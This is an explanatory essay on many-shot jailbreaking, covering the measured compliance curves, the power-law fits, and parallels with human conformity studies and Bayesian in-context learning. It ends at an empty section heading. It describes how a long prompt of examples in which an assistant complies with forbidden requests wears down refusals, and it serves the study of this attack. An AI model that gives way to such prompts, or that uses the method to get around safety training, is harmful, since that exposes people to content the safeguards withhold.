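# Many-shot jailbreaking: in-context learning or a motive to conform?

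## What happens when a long prompt is filled with examples of misbehavior?

In many-shot jailbreaking, a language model stops refusing requests it was trained to refuse after a prompt that contains dozens to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with such requests. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce answers its developer trained it to withhold. A "shot" is a machine learning term for one worked example, here a question with its answer. The name and the first systematic measurements come from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and its collaborators.

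In its basic form, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying and ends with one more question, with no argument for complying. The effect resembles how people often join in when they see everyone around them doing something. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what happens inside the model.

### From prediction to refusal

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. It produces all its text this way, including refusals.

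Developers set the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, in stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues whatever kind of text it receives and has not been specifically trained to refuse. Refusals come from post-training. Developers first train the model on sample instructions with good responses, then reward the responses that people prefer and penalize the others. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the second step with a user who asks how to embezzle money, where the preferred response declines to help.

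After post-training, the model by default plays a helpful character, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the Assistant. The paper also describes an earlier way to get a similar character. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant in a model's prompt, before the user's request, which made a helpful answer the most probable continuation. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same method with examples of misbehavior, to make a harmful answer more probable.

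Almost all chat models use a format that labels each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or the assistant (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*). The model receives the whole conversation as one long document with these labels in it, so an earlier answer that the model wrote can look the same as one that somebody else wrote.

Most current models are transformers, a network design that uses a mechanism called attention. At each token, units called attention heads draw on earlier tokens and weight some more heavily than others. The answer to the 129th question in a prompt can therefore depend on the 128 answers before it. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many examples a prompt can hold. Anil and colleagues report that it grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to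 as many as 10 million, the length of several novels. Before then, prompts often had no room for hundreds of examples.

A model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word into French without being told to. This is in-context learning, a well-known and mostly welcome effect in which examples in a prompt change a model's behavior without changing its weights. The examples change only the activations, which are the temporary values the network computes while it processes the text. A new conversation without the examples therefore starts from the same model as before.

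### The original experiments

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of unwanted behavior. Each prompt held a series of example questions and answers showing the behavior, then ended with a new question. One set of questions asked for things that the usage policies of large AI companies forbid, such as deceptive content. Another came from an existing collection of yes/no questions about personality, in which some answers indicate traits such as narcissism or psychopathy. The third consisted of ordinary, friendly questions, paired in the examples with insulting replies.

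A harmless version of the experiment could use a personality trait. Suppose a model with no examples in its prompt describes its character as quiet and would answer "no" to "Do you like being the center of attention?" The experiment would put a hundred similar questions before that one, about parties, speeches and meeting strangers, each with the answer an extrovert would give. It would then measure how much the probability of "yes" to the final question rises, and how that depends on the number of examples.

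The pattern is clearest in the deception category on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. With one, two or four examples, the model gave a harmful answer 0.4% of the time, or once in 256. The rate rose to about 6% at 16 examples, 18% at 32, 37% at 64, 51% at 128 and 73% at 205. At 205 examples, the rates were lower for discrimination (68%), illegal or regulated goods (57%) and violent or hateful content (39%). Anil and colleagues lengthened these prompts to nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, stresses that a handful of examples still leads to a refusal, while a very large number overrides the safety training.

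The rates depend on a classifier that separated refusals from harmful answers. The classifier was again Claude 2.0, prompted with about a dozen labeled examples, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. An error rate of about 2% could explain the differences among the very low rates at the start, but not the climb from 6% to 73%.

The number of examples needed varies widely with the behavior. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight examples, whereas deceptive requests needed about 128 to reach the same level. For the personality questions, Anil and colleagues compared five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough for all five to adopt the unwanted answers. These models came from four developers with different training methods, so a quirk of one company's safety training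 cannot be the cause.

Other tests found similar results, though none was fully independent. A separate group within the original team wrote its own code and tried the method on HarmBench, a public set of test requests. Claude 2.0 complied in 31% of cases when given 128 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery later found the same kind of curve on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller and newer Meta model, with up to 48 examples. Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper. Most of the models tested date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how often a current model would comply. The shape of the curve matters more than its height on any one model for understanding what causes the effect.

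### A law for the effect

Compliance rates are too coarse for studying that form closely. A model that refuses 256 times out of 256 has a compliance rate of zero, even if a harmful answer has just become a hundred times more likely. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of an answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.6, and 0.0001 gives 9.2, so a lower value means a more likely answer. Pre-training reduces the same quantity, since, as Jurafsky and Martin show, the training loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true next token.

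The experimenter supplies a particular answer and records the probability the model assigns to it, so no answers need to be sampled. Because the model processes text from left to right, a single pass through a prompt with 100 question-answer pairs yields 100 measurements. The first answer is measured with no examples before it, the second with one, and so on.

Averaged over many questions, the results followed a simple formula on all three kinds of behavior:

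mean negative log-likelihood = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. C sets how far above K the curve is with one example, so a large C means that the behavior starts out very unlikely. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as examples are added.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line, log(mean negative log-likelihood) = log C − α · log n. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, log C is the intercept, the height of the line at n = 1, and α is how steeply the line falls. When K is positive, the line bends and levels off toward the floor. The intercept and slope can change separately, so they help describe the effects of safety training. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, it mainly raised the intercept, while Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning also flattened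 the slope.

As an invented example, suppose that C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that the answer in question is the extrovert's "yes" from the questionnaire above. Because α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the answer's negative log-likelihood.

| Examples (n) | Mean negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
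| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

The same rule holds from the first example to the last, and the middle column shows no sudden change. In the last column, the model seems to resist at first and give way somewhere between 16 and 256 examples, but this appearance comes from turning logarithms back into probabilities.

The law also explains how adding examples can bring diminishing returns, as Jurafsky and Martin describe for ordinary prompts, but still matter when the examples number in the hundreds. In the invented case, going from one example to four lowers the negative log-likelihood by 5, while going from 64 to 256 lowers it by only 0.625. Yet that smaller drop raises the typical probability from 29% to 54%.

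The "typical probability" is a geometric mean, because it comes from averaging logarithms and converting back, so it is not a compliance rate. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one question and 0.1 to another, and both are asked equally often, it will say "yes" about half the time over many trials, but the geometric mean is 0.3. A few questions on which the model almost never gives the answer can pull the geometric mean far below the actual compliance rate.

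The gap is enormous for long answers. The score adds up over every token of one particular text, so the negative log-likelihoods on the forbidden requests were in the hundreds, which correspond to probabilities of practically zero. Claude 2.0 still complied with more than a third of the deceptive requests at 64 examples, because there are countless ways to word a compliant answer and the score covers only one. The law describes how strongly the examples push the model toward an answer, but compliance rates have to be measured by counting compliant answers.

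The power law also fits imperfectly. On the personality questions, the straight line appeared only once there were enough examples, and a pure power law gives an infinite value at n = 0. Anil and colleagues also tried a variant, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c sets roughly how many examples it takes before the power law applies. This variant stays finite at zero examples and described the early part of the psychopathy curves well, though they concede that an extra parameter makes any formula easier to fit. They give no error bars, arguing that the trend across many datasets is more valuable than a precise result on one. That seems fair for the claim that a power law is a good summary, but it is weaker support for fine comparisons between exponents.

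### The same curve on harmless questions

Anil and colleagues also looked for this power law in six question sets unrelated to harm, including trivia, common-sense reasoning, logic puzzles and a test of common misconceptions. The negative log-likelihood of the answers again fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. This agrees with earlier work that found a model's prediction error declines as a power law in the amount of preceding text. Anil and colleagues concluded that many-shot jailbreaking probably works through the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, a developer would find it very hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

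The inference is reasonable but not strong. The harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, while the jailbreaking tests used post-trained models, so the two sets of curves differ in more than the kind of question. A shared curve can also have unrelated causes. Anil and colleagues give a small mathematical model of in-context learning in which an attention head averages information from all the examples. The average becomes less noisy as examples accumulate, and the gap between the model's success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They then find a second source of a 1/n law in the same model, unrelated to noise: as the prompt grows, a smaller share of the head's attention goes to the marker at the very start of the text. Since two different processes produce the same exponent even in this simple model, a power law in a real network is not enough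 by itself to identify the process behind it.

A similar curve appears for trivia answers and logic puzzles, which involve no refusal for the examples to break down. This counts against any explanation that applies only to misbehavior, such as a safety filter that wears out under repetition, because the similarity would then be a coincidence.

### Larger models

Larger models are generally better at picking up a task from examples, so a shared mechanism suggests that they should also be more susceptible to this effect. Anil and colleagues mostly found this. They compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all post-trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a separate power law to each. The larger models tended to have larger exponents and to need fewer examples for the same result.

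In an appendix to the same paper, however, Anil and colleagues fitted a single formula to models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on two ordinary benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The formula adds a term that depends only on the number of examples to one that depends only on the size of the model. The exponent for examples is therefore the same for small and large models, and extra size only lowers the floor. The formula fitted both benchmarks accurately but did not fit the psychopathy questions.

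The two findings on whether larger models learn faster from the examples or just start from a better position may conflict less than they seem to, because a high floor can make the slope look shallower. In the invented case above, 16 examples cut the negative log-likelihood from 10 to 2.5, a factor of four. If we add a floor of K = 5 and change nothing else, it falls from 15 to 7.5, a factor of two. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two points would then give an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Small models with high floors could appear to learn slowly for this reason alone.

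It is unclear whether that explains the result on the Claude 2.0 family. The two benchmarks involved an older line of models, and the formula's failure on the psychopathy questions suggests that size may really change how fast models learn some behaviors. The safer conclusion is that larger models often needed fewer examples in these experiments, since the evidence doesn't show that they have steeper slopes in general.

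### Four candidate explanations

These measurements don't establish why the examples work. There are four proposed explanations, and more than one could be true, because some describe parts of the network and others describe what those parts do together. The first is that the model uses the examples as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, and a long run of compliant answers makes it more likely that the next answer in such a text also complies. The second is that attention heads pick up the pattern of the earlier answers and carry it forward to the new question. The third, which draws on Marks and colleagues' account of post-training, is that the examples move the model away from the Assistant and toward a different character who would answer such questions. The fourth, which applies the comparison with a crowd literally, is that the model has something like a wish to conform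 and complies because the assistant in the examples did.

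## What would count as a motive to conform?

The idea that a model has something like a wish to conform comes from social psychology, where researchers have studied since the 1950s why people follow a group. They think people do this partly to fit in and partly because they take others' behavior as evidence. These two causes can produce the same behavior, and the human experiments are useful here mainly because some tried to separate them.

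### Asch's line judgments

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, began publishing the best-known conformity experiments in 1951. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full account. A group of male college students looked at a line and took turns calling out which of three other lines had the same length. Students who judged alone erred less than 1% of the time. In the group, all the students except one were secretly working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, these accomplices all named the same wrong line, and the real participant heard all but one of them before answering.

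The 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 rounds. About a quarter of them were never wrong, while another quarter were wrong on eight or more rounds. Most answers were still correct, so participants usually relied more on the lines they saw than on the group.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports how participants' error rate varied with the makeup of the group. Participants erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and the rate stayed between 31% and 37% for groups of up to fifteen. One ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. More surprisingly, a dissenter who chose an even worse line than the majority reduced the error rate to 9%. This dissenter did not support the correct answer, but did show that people in the room could be wrong. It also meant that a participant who disagreed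 with the majority was not the only one to do so, which would matter a great deal to somebody afraid of standing out.

Participants also conformed less when they answered privately. In one variation, 14 participants arrived "late" and wrote their answers down while the others continued to speak aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual level. The privacy was incomplete, because all but one of them assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's. The remaining errors could come from doubt about the lines or from worry about how disagreement would look.

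Asch also tried to wear people down with 36 wrong majorities in a row. The error rate was 37.6%, almost the same as in the shorter experiment, and it didn't rise significantly from the first third of the rounds to the last. Nobody who held out for the first eight rounds gave in later. Repetition alone therefore had little effect on these participants, whereas a many-shot prompt depends on it to work.

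In interviews afterward, some participants who had given in said they had decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some said they had seen the lines correctly but couldn't bear to oppose the group openly, and a few said they hadn't wanted to spoil the experimenter's results.

The basic finding has held up well. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 line-judgment experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people followed the wrong majority 29% of the time, or 25% in strict replications. The gap between people under group pressure and people judging alone averaged 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect by psychology's usual standards. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and was higher in countries where surveys found that people put more weight on shared goals. People in different countries presumably see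 lines equally well, so the pattern suggests that how much people value agreement matters, though the meta-analysis didn't measure this in the participants themselves.

More recently, Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, each seated among five accomplices. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Participants also conformed on questions without a correct answer. On yes/no questions about politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power, the share of participants who said "yes" was on average 38 percentage points higher when the accomplices had said "yes" than when they had said "no".

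### Evidence or approval

Deutsch and Gerard argued in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) that experiments like Asch's mix two kinds of influence. Informational influence means following others because their behavior is evidence about what is true or right. Normative influence means following them to gain approval or avoid rejection. Either can occur without the other, because people sometimes say things they don't believe in order to please friends, and sometimes believe an opponent they don't want to please. Deutsch and Gerard also imagine someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gave a different answer. That person might well change their judgment without seeking the instrument's approval.

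Their experiment, on 101 students at New York University, was designed to vary one influence while holding the other constant. Some students faced three accomplices in person. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed three fellow students' answers but were controlled by the experimenters. A third group, behind the same partitions, were told that they belonged to a team and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theater tickets. In two more versions, students wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, on an erasable pad or a sheet of paper.

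Each student went through 24 rounds with a wrong majority, half with the lines in view and half from memory.

| Condition | Mean errors out of 24 | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 30% |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 | 25% |
| Behind partitions, as a team | 12.47 | 52% |
| Behind partitions, own answer first on an erasable pad | 3.90 | 16% |
| Behind partitions, own answer first on paper | 1.37 | 6% |

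The partitions reduced errors only modestly, and students behind them still made far more errors than people who judge alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of the remaining error to informational influence. But many students hadn't realized that the others couldn't identify their answers, so some of those errors may also reflect concern about approval.

Belonging to a team doubled the errors, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the 15 team members spontaneously mentioned feeling obligated to the others, and none of the students in the matching condition without a team did. This is the study's best evidence for a motive, but Deutsch and Gerard assumed that students trusted the others' eyesight equally in both conditions. A student who knows that three teammates are competing for a prize has some extra reason to think they are looking carefully.

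Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren drew a related distinction in 1990 between descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what most people approve of). In one of their experiments, drivers returning to a parking garage found a handbill on the windshield. In a clean garage 14% of them dropped it on the ground, compared with 32% in a littered one. When the drivers had just watched someone else litter, the gap widened, to 6% in the clean garage and 54% in the littered one. Seeing someone litter apparently drew their attention to the state of the floor, and so to what most people did there.

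The vocabulary is confusing because a descriptive norm can work entirely through informational influence, as what most people do is often sensible. The examples in a basic many-shot prompt supply only a descriptive norm. They show how the assistant in the text behaves, but don't indicate that anyone would approve of the next answer or object to a refusal.

### How influence grows with numbers

In 1981, the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general law for how social influence depends on the number of people who exert it. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, write it as:

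I = s · N^t

Here I is the impact on a person, N is the number of people exerting influence, and s is the impact of one person alone. The exponent t is below 1, so each additional person adds less than the one before. If t is 0.5, for example, doubling the impact takes four times as many people.

Some of the best data came from a 1968 experiment in which Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley had 154 high school students judge lines alongside one to seven accomplices. Latane and Wolf fitted the curve 14 · N^0.46 to the results, where N is the number of accomplices. The curve puts conformity at 14% with one accomplice and about 34% with seven. It accounted for 80% of the variation between group sizes, compared with 61% for a straight line.

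In a study on the Ohio State University campus, Latané and a colleague asked 1,008 people to sign their names under "yes" or "no" on questions about local newspapers. Some sheets already carried up to 12 signatures, all on one side. When there was one signature, about 20% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other side switched. The curve fitted to this percentage was 24 · N^0.38, where N is the number of signatures. The earlier signers were strangers who weren't present, so they could hardly have punished anyone for disagreeing.

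In another experiment, participants had no group to conform to and were only gathering information. They read one-word descriptions of a stranger, each from a different acquaintance of that person, and rated how much they expected to like the stranger. When the descriptions were all positive or all negative, the ratings shifted by 22 · N^0.49, with nearly the same exponent as in the line judgments.

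Worry about other people's opinions can produce a similar curve. In *Cross-modality matches suggest anticipated stage fright a multiplicative power function of audience*, Latane and Harkins (1976) asked people to imagine performing in front of 1 to 16 others and to show how tense they would feel by adjusting the loudness of a tone or the brightness of a light. Tension grew as a power of audience size, with an exponent of about 0.6. An imagined audience provides no evidence about what is correct, so informational influence cannot explain this curve.

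Diminishing returns don't show whether people are weighing evidence or seeking approval, and even a close match between human and model curves wouldn't establish the cause. Latane and Wolf accept that their theory predicts the size of an influence and not the process behind it. They also argue that numbers should strengthen both kinds of influence, because a larger majority is better evidence about reality and has more power to reward and punish.

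The law isn't well established even as a description. It implies that the first opponent should have the largest effect, but in Asch's data the third added the most. Latane and Wolf suggest that Asch's college students trusted their eyes enough to need some pressure before they would yield at all. When Bond and Smith compared the power law with a straight line and an S-shaped curve across the American experiments, all three fitted about equally well.

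### Consistency with one's own past

In all these conformity experiments, the participant learns what other people think. A many-shot prompt, however, usually labels every example answer as the assistant's own. If we compare the model to a person, its position is more like that of someone reading a long record of their own past answers than that of a student outvoted by eight others. The closer human parallel may therefore be people's tendency to stay consistent with their own past behavior.

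The classic study is by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, who described the foot-in-the-door technique in 1966. They asked California residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving, raised agreement to almost half. A different person made the second request, so the participants weren't trying to please somebody they already knew. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree once come to see themselves as people who do this kind of thing. The effect is usually much smaller than it was here, and a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found it weak on average.

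Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from about the same time, offers a general explanation for such effects. Bem proposed that when people's inner feelings are faint or unclear, they infer their attitudes from their behavior, much as an outside observer would. Somebody who reads a hundred of their own answers to the extroversion questionnaire from the previous section, all saying that they love parties and speeches, might conclude that they are outgoing and answer "yes" to the next question as well. They would be treating their past answers as evidence, which is closely related to informational influence and requires no wish to be consistent.

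People may also want to be consistent, or at least to seem consistent. Deutsch and Gerard counted this as normative influence, because their definition included people's expectations of themselves. In their experiment, students who first wrote their own answer on an erasable pad made a third fewer errors than those who wrote nothing. Writing on paper cut errors by more than three quarters. These students were told not to sign the sheet and that nobody would collect it, but Deutsch and Gerard suspected they still felt that others might see it. If so, an audience makes people stick more firmly to what they have already said, which looks more like a motive than like Bem's self-observation.

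Another result from the same study is closer to many-shot prompting. Students who started by judging the lines from memory, when it is easier to give in, averaged 5.71 errors over both series, compared with 4.12 for those who started with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard thought that giving in once made people more likely to do so again. Bem's theory would also fit, since a student who has just deferred to the others several times might infer that their own eyes are unreliable.

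The parallel with one's own past is also imperfect, because Freedman and Fraser's residents really had accepted the small sign, whereas the experimenter writes the answers in a many-shot prompt. A closer comparison would be a person with no memory who finds a forged diary, which could still shape their view of themselves if they took it as genuine. The amounts also differ, since one small favor was enough to change what the residents agreed to, but Claude 2.0 still refused almost every deceptive request after four examples.

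### Tests that don't require consciousness

Here, a system has a motive to conform if it chooses its behavior because of the approval or rejection it expects to follow. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings. An experimenter can test for such a motive by changing the consequences of agreeing while keeping the evidence about the right answer the same, which should change the behavior. If only the evidence changes, a system motivated only by approval should behave as before.

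People respond to both kinds of change, so the tests measure how much each influence contributes. Researchers can run them on a model using the harmless extroversion questionnaire, keeping the hundred "yes" answers the same and varying what the prompt says about them.

Someone weighing evidence should follow people who are likely to be right, while someone seeking approval should follow people whose opinion of them matters. In the American studies that Bond and Smith reviewed, participants conformed less when the majority were outsiders. Outsiders can judge lines as well as anyone, so this points toward approval, although the effect was no longer significant in the analyses that covered all countries and included cultural values. To test a model, an experimenter could attribute the same answers to the assistant itself, to other assistants or to unrelated strangers. If the answers had a stronger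 effect when attributed to the assistant itself, that would favor self-consistency over following peers. If the attribution made no difference, neither would be a good explanation.

**Whether the sources are independent.** Nine people who copy the first speaker add almost nothing to the evidence, but their disapproval is as unpleasant as anyone else's. David Wilder found in 1977 that four people who seemed to have judged separately were more persuasive than four who had judged as one group, which is what informational influence predicts. But many of Asch's participants went along with the majority even though they suspected its members were "sheep" following the first person to answer. A model that only weighs evidence should react less to a hundred "yes" answers if it is told in the prompt that they are copies of a single person's answers.

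A motive to conform should weaken when nobody will see the answer, because a private answer can't win approval, whereas evidence is just as useful in private. Results in humans are mixed. Written answers cut errors by two thirds in Asch's experiment, and partitions cut them by about a sixth in Deutsch and Gerard's. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments where the majority would learn the participant's answer and those where it wouldn't. But only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, so their analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

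**Consequences of disagreement.** A motive to avoid rejection should produce more conformity when rejection hurts more. The theater tickets are an example, since they gave the students a team to let down. The most informative test would reverse the incentive by stating in the prompt that the earlier respondents admire people who disagree with them. Someone who wants their approval should then answer "no" more often, while someone who treats their answers as evidence about the question should still lean toward "yes". Continuing the pattern would also produce "yes".

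A motive is directed at an outcome, which can usually be reached in several ways. A person who wants to be accepted but can't bring themselves to give the wrong answer may apologize, flatter the others or look for a compromise. Dissenters in Asch's experiments spoke in a low voice or smiled in embarrassment. When the majority chose the worst line, about a fifth of the errors were compromises, in which the participant picked the wrong line that was closer to the correct length. An experimenter could test a model for such a motive by instructing it to answer "no" and checking whether it tries to please the earlier respondents in other ways. A model with the motive should also conform less once it has secured their approval by other means. There is no reason to expect either behavior from a mechanism that only continues a run of "yes" answers.

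This last test is the most demanding, and I would give it the most weight if the results conflicted.

The other four are easier to pass by imitation. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who give in when others are watching or when disagreeing would hurt them, so a model could reproduce those patterns just by predicting what a person would do. It is harder to predict an unfamiliar way of winning approval in a situation that few texts describe.

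Failing a test wouldn't rule out a motive to conform either, because people don't clearly pass every test. In Franzen and Mader's study, participants' scores on a need-for-approval questionnaire were unrelated to how often they conformed in the sample as a whole, though there was a small positive link among women.

A basic many-shot prompt contains no mention of an audience, a reward for agreeing or a penalty for refusing. The model could still have a motive to conform if training had taught it to expect approval for carrying on as before. In that case, telling the model that approval now depends on something else should weaken the effect of the examples, even if the examples themselves don't change.

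## Does the model infer which kind of text the examples come from?

Language models have a counterpart to informational influence that doesn't depend on an audience or approval. If an extrovert filled in the first hundred answers of a questionnaire, the next answer will probably be an extrovert's too. A model that predicts text well should therefore use the earlier answers to narrow down who is answering, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to.

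Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), credits them with the first account of this kind. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a weight before seeing the evidence (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one (the posterior). The theory is that a language model's predictions come out as if it had followed these steps. The inference would be implicit because nobody programs the steps into the model.

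### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues use a prompt with two examples, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". "A physicist" would be just as true, but both examples pair a name with a nationality, as the opening of a short biography does, and the model continues in the same way.

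The explanation relies on latent concepts, unobserved properties that shape a whole document, such as its topic or format. To predict the later sentences of a biography, a model has to infer from the earlier ones that it is reading a biography. Xie and colleagues propose that models infer concepts from prompts in the same way. The examples in a prompt share a concept, and each further example raises that concept's posterior probability. The model's prediction is an average over concepts weighted by their posteriors, so once a single concept holds nearly all the weight, the prediction is close to what that concept alone would give.

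A list of examples nevertheless differs from ordinary text. After "German", a real biography goes on to an occupation, whereas the list jumps to Mahatma Gandhi. Such a prompt is improbable under every concept the model has learned, so inference by Bayes' rule might lead to the wrong one. Xie and colleagues proved that this inference still reaches the right concept in a simplified world where every document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and produces a token at each step. For a biography, the states could be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the concept sets the probability of moving from one to another.

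The proof needs a condition called distinguishability, which requires each example to provide more evidence for the right concept over any other than the error introduced by the unnatural jumps between examples. The ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong concept to its probability under the right one then shrinks exponentially as examples are added. When concepts are too similar to meet the condition, the expected error still falls as the individual examples get longer, because both the questions and the answers contain clues about the concept.

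The theorem also assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the right concept occurred in it. The first assumption is false of any real model, so the theorem shows what an ideal predictor would do, but not how closely real networks approximate it. For many-shot jailbreaking, the second assumption means that the training text included speakers who answer harmful questions, which is plausible for text collected from the web.

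To see whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC from a mixture of hidden Markov models and trained small networks on it from scratch. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples in their prompts, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning did not emerge when the training data lacked the shared concepts. Because LSTMs have no attention heads, attention can't be necessary for in-context learning, although the models that people use may still rely on it.

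The experiments also showed effects that the theory doesn't explain. Larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones, even when both predicted the training data equally well, and the order of the examples mattered.

### Two hypotheses

Two concepts are enough to show the arithmetic, though a model would have to weigh a great many. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a questionnaire records an extrovert's answers rather than an introvert's. Extroverts give the outgoing answer to 90% of the questions, and introverts to 10%. Each outgoing answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After three outgoing answers the odds are 729 to 1,000, and after four they are about 6.6 to 1 in favor of the extrovert.

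Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into a sum:

log odds after N examples = b + λN

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds (−6.9 in this case) and λ is the amount each example adds (2.2). The two hypotheses are equally likely when the log odds are zero. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), an S-shaped curve that stays near zero while the log odds are strongly negative, rises steeply as they pass zero, and then flattens near one.

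Four examples is far fewer than the dozens that models needed in the experiments of Anil and colleagues. The switch would take more examples if each one were weaker evidence. If extroverts gave the outgoing answer 55% of the time and introverts 45%, it would take 35.

The shape of the curve is harder to reconcile with the power laws that Anil and colleagues found. With the original numbers, as the probability of the extrovert approaches 1, the probability of an outgoing answer approaches 0.9 and the negative log-likelihood approaches a floor of 0.105. The gap above that floor is 0.015 after five examples, 0.0017 after six and 0.00019 after seven. It shrinks about ninefold with every example because each one divides the remaining odds of an introvert by nine. This decay is exponential, and weaker evidence would make it slower but still exponential. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5,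 cutting the gap to a ninth takes 81 times as many examples.

This doesn't rule out Bayesian inference, since the exponential comes from choosing between separate hypotheses with each example given full weight. Suppose instead that people can give the outgoing answer at any rate between 0% and 100%, and that the model starts by assigning equal probability to every rate. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another outgoing answer after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The negative log-likelihood then falls roughly as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. So a Bayesian learner can produce a power law if it is estimating a quantity such as this rate. Exponents below 1 would need a further explanation.

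### Discounting the evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the two hypotheses and make each example count for less as the prompt grows. They call the target behavior one concept and everything else its complement. If every example fits the target, undiscounted evidence grows in proportion to N. They then take the power law from earlier experiments as given, so that the negative log-likelihood of the nth answer lies A/n^α above its floor. Adding this up over the first N examples gives approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), provided that α is below 1. Dividing the total by N gives the discount, and applying the discount to evidence that would otherwise equal N leads to:

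log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

The constant γ = A/(1−α) sets the overall strength of the evidence. With γ = 0.7 and α = 0.3, the first example adds 0.7 to the log odds, but the hundredth adds only 0.12.

The formula also gives the number of examples at which the target becomes more likely than its complement. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, b is −6.9, so N^0.7 has to reach 6.9/0.7, or 9.9, which takes about 26 examples. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, it takes about 71.

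| Examples | Probability of the target, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Probability of the target, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.01% |
| 32 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 128 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Making the target a thousand times less likely at the start multiplies the required number of examples by only 2.7. If safety training works by lowering the prior, even a very large reduction delays the switch by only a modest factor. At 16 examples, the model with the lower prior still looks safe, although its log odds have already moved more than a third of the way to the switch.

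### Experiments with examples and steering

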